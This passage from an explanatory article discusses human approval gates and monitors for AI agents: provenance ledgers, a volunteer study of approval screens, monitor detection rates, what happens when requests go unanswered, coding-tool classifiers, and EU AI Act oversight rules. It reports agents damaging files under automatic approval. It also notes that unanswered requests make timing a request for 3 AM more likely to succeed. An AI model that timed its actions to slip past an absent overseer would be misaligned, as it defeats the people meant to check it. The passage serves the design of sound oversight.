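2. When the agent creates a file *z*′ from sources *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the ledger passes on the ancestry *L* of every source: *L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ). The report therefore counts as derived from raw invoice rows even if the agent copied only part of them.
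3. Before a consequential action, a monitor compares its combined effect with the user's instructions. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".
4. The approval screen shows the original restriction, the exact action, and a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". The sentence links to the recorded events behind it. The screen leaves the verdict to the person.

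Hossain and colleagues tested the screen with 80 unpaid volunteers in four groups of 20. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions:

| What the screen showed | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 | 23.4 seconds |
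| Also the instructions and a full log | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged by the ledger | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts in any form. After statistical adjustment, the ledger's advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain across several steps, each group approved 7 of 30. Real violations are much rarer than the study's one request in two, so people at a working gate would probably be less alert than the participants were.

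The volunteers saw correct statements of the consequences, but in practice the monitor has to find the consequences first. In a separate test, it detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. If people refused the detected violations at the ledger group's rate of 76%, and caught none of the others, they would refuse 68% of all violations (0.89 × 0.76).

The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. When it blocked both violations and unknowns, runs with an unauthorised effect fell from 52 to 6 of 120 with one small language model and from 58 to 7 with another. With each model, four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks finished. But when the researchers removed part of the record, blocking the unknowns cut legitimate task completion to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknowns to a person and stating what evidence is missing, but this helps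 only if someone is available to answer.

### What happens when nobody answers

If nobody answers, the software can refuse the action, keep waiting, or go ahead. Let *u* be the share of requests that nobody answers before the deadline, and suppose that harmful requests go unanswered as often as others. The share of harmful effects stopped is then

- *g* × (1 − *u*) × *r* if the software goes ahead
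- *g* × (*u* + (1 − *u*) × *r*) if it refuses

With *g* = 0.9, *r* = 0.5 and a fifth of requests unanswered, the gate stops 36% of harmful effects if unanswered requests go ahead and 54% if they are refused. Refusing them also blocks a fifth of the legitimate requests.

If those blocked requests make the agent's work fail every night while the supervisor is asleep, the staff have a reason to switch the gate off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage by agents. In 80 of them, the agent's actions had run with automatic approval, which some users chose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

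Waiting lets the facts go out of date, and it can also leave the supervisor with a backlog. If the agent asks ten questions an hour for 16 hours overnight, the supervisor finds 160 in the morning. Answering them at 90 seconds each takes four hours, during which another 40 arrive, so many people would start approving in bulk.

Going ahead without an answer creates no such pressure, because nobody's work stops. For the same reason, people may not notice that the gate has stopped protecting anything. A request at 3 AM also becomes more likely to succeed than the same request at noon, which helps anyone who can choose when to send it.

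Coding tools reduce the problem by asking less often. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent is told why and looks for a safer approach. According to Anthropic, the tool asks a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and if the run has no interface for asking, it ends. Cursor reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted.

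The default can also depend on whether the action is reversible. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. For irreversible ones, the shop should name a deputy who can answer before the deadline, and refuse the action if nobody does.

### What the EU AI Act asks of human oversight

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the EU AI Act's requirement that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, and to interpret, override or reverse its output. Overseers must also be able to stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state". A stop that leaves a worker thread paying refunds, as in Khan's tests, would be unlikely to meet that requirement.

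The article doesn't require approval before every action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 does not apply yet, because the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI covered by the product rules in Annex I, they apply from August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An ordinary refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

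The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This will be difficult to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there are no clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective or whether a person recognises the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A supervisor who understands the bias may still approve requests unread when there are 160 of them to clear.

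### What the person adds

A person may have information that the software lacks. The supervisor recognised that the customer's photo showed a product the shop doesn't sell, and no record of the order contained that fact. In Anthropic's study of why users interrupt Claude Code, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections.

In the test with 1,053 people, human review added little to the classifier. The testers refused only six dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. But the testers were unfamiliar with the environment they were working in. A developer who knows which database holds live data might have done better.

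Approval also establishes accountability. If a customer or an auditor questions a refund, the shop can name the person who approved it and ask them why. But if that person lacked the time, information or authority to refuse, holding them accountable is unfair, and the gate mainly gives the shop someone to blame.

A gate can also deter careless requests. A developer who knows that a colleague will read the agent's request to delete a database has a reason to narrow the request first. Approval records can't show how often this happens, because they contain only the requests that were submitted. The deterrent weakens once developers learn that their colleague approves everything.

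Even Anthropic, which now lets a classifier make most of these decisions, recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.
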